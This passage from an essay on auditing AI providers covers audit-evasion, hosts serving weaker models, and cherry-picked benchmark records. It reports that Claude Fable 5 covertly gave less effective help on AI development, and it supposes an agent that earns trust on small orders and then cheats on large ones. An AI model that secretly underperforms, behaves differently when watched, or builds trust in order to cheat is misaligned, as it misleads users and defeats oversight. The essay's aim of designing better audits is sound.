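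Auditors who use anonymous accounts can still be identified by their questions. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the model it advertises. Audit requests should therefore look like ordinary use rather than come from a fixed list of well-known questions.

A model may perform differently for customers than for an auditor even if no one intended to deceive. When Artificial Analysis (2026) compared companies that host the same freely available model, some companies' versions scored 22% on a test of using software tools, while its own copy scored 37%. It attributes such gaps to cost-cutting, different settings and bugs. Whatever the cause, a record earned with one host may not hold for customers of another.

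Sometimes a regulator can't buy answers anonymously, because the provider has to process a special file of cases. Godinot and colleagues describe an audit that compares how often a system approves people from two groups. If the file has 200 people from each group, the provider can hide a one-point gap by changing just two answers. They propose making the provider answer a much larger set of cases and using cryptography to conceal which ones the auditor will count.

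With 10,000 cases, hiding the same gap would take about 50 changes. If the auditor secretly collected the answers ordinary customers get in a random 5% of the cases, she would have a 10% chance of catching at least one of two changes, but a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50. She would need to collect 500 answers for the larger file, instead of 20.

Even a good anonymous audit can miss a change that affects only a few customers. In June 2026, the journalist Sharon Goldman reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that researchers had accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Fable 5 had been giving less effective help with developing advanced language models, without telling users. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to a statement Zvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and it soon made the limits visible.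 Anthropic wasn't trying to fool auditors, but at that rate an auditor who sent 200 requests typical of all traffic would have had only about a 6% chance of including even one affected request. Users who do unusual work therefore need a track record based on requests like their own.

### Dropping the versions that failed

Suppose a developer sells five versions of a program in a year, each to the same number of customers, and the versions are right in 92%, 91%, 90%, 84% and 83% of cases. The average is 88%. If the developer withdraws the last two and deletes their records, the average rises to 91%. Customers won't find the withdrawal suspicious, because developers replace their models every few weeks.

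Fund companies have long had this option too. *Star Creation* explains that they close the incubated funds that do badly without telling investors, so luck looks like skill. On the Arena, it was the organisers who removed models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had all but stopped appearing in votes, though the official list of retired models had only 47. The Arena now says it keeps a public list of every model it retires.

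The investment industry has a rule against this kind of omission. CFA Institute's *Global Investment Performance Standards (GIPS®) for Firms* (2019) requires firms that follow it to group accounts with similar strategies into "composites". They must put every actual, fee-paying account that they manage at their own discretion for a single client into at least one composite, which prevents them from "cherry-picking their best performance". They must show at least five years of results for a composite, or all of its results if it is younger, and then add another year annually until they show ten.

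The rule for funds with many investors is looser. CFA Institute's *Ten Takeaways from the GIPS Standards Conference* (2020) explains that, since the 2020 edition, such a fund must go into a composite only if it fits that composite's definition.

An equivalent rule for AI would require a developer to include every version that paying customers had used for a given task in, say, the past five years, which would keep the two failed versions in the average. It wouldn't cover versions tested only in private, just as the GIPS rule presumably doesn't cover an incubated fund with no paying clients. For those, customers need the rule that a record starts with new cases after release.

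Firms choose whether to follow GIPS and whether to have an outsider verify that they do. The standards work to the extent that large investors insist on them. A developer could also escape its history by restarting under a new name. It would then have to sell as cheaply as any newcomer in Shapiro's model, but if its record was bad enough, it would lose little by doing so.

### Earning a record on small decisions

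A purchasing agent places 9,990 orders of $50 and gets all of them right. It also places ten orders of $100,000 and gets four wrong. Its accuracy is 99.96%, but the wrong orders account for $400,000 of the roughly $1.5 million it spent, or 27%.

The agent's developer need not have planned this, since large orders may simply be harder, but a dishonest developer could do it on purpose. Even the firm in the earlier example, whose reputation was worth 90, would cheat for a single gain of more than 90. A long run of honest small jobs may persuade a customer to offer it a job large enough to make cheating worthwhile. Many of Jones and colleagues' students were similarly misled when an assistant that had always been right gave a wrong answer.

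Incubated funds are a milder precedent. *Star Creation* says that some companies subsidise these funds in ways that stop once the public can buy them. A 30% return under those conditions, presumably on little money, did not show how the fund would perform with $2 billion.

Weighting the record by value would expose the agent's problem. GIPS does this for investments by requiring a composite's return to reflect the size of each account, so a loss in a large account counts for more. But the agent has placed only ten large orders, too few to measure its error rate on them with any precision.

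A company can also limit what the agent may do alone. Suppose a person's check costs $20 per order, and a mistake loses the whole sum. Leaving $2,000 orders unchecked is worthwhile only if the agent gets fewer than 1% of them wrong, and showing this takes 300 error-free orders of that size by the 3/n rule. For $100,000 orders, the rate has to be below 0.02%, which takes 15,000 error-free orders to show. Few companies will place that many, so a person should keep approving the large orders however good the agent's record is on small ones.

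### Whether reputation is harder to game

A developer can game its reputation too, often with less effort. Suppose two models are equally good, and chance decides which one leads on each of 20 benchmarks. Each developer has a better than 99% chance of leading on at least five. It can then announce only the benchmarks where it leads, without running extra tests or misreporting a score.

A developer can also choose how to run a test. A founder of Artificial Analysis recalls that when Google needed a score to show that Gemini 1.0 Ultra was better than GPT-4, it gave the model 32 worked examples in every topic. Artificial Analysis decided to run all its tests itself partly because developers were prompting their models in different ways.

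Developers don't seem to inflate every score they report. When Epoch AI ran a science benchmark itself, its results were close to the developers'. For example, Meta reported 69.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and Epoch measured 67.0%, a gap that chance could easily explain. So the developers' choice of benchmarks probably misleads buyers more than the scores do.

Defenders of reputation can answer that a published number is more dangerous because people act on it. Surgeons turned away sick patients when the state began to publish their death rates, but hadn't done so to protect their general reputations. Similarly, a hospital might stop checking an AI system's answers because of an audited 3% error rate, but stay cautious if it knew only that the developer was famous.

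That is a good reason to include the refusals, the case mix and the withdrawn versions in any published record. With those figures, a customer can correct many of the distortions herself, as she can with systems A and B. If a developer shows her only its five best benchmarks out of 20, she can't correct for the selection unless somebody publishes the other 15.

An unaudited record, however, may be worse than no record. Its developer can easily use every method described here, and the result looks more precise than a reputation, as Workado's claim of 98% accuracy did.
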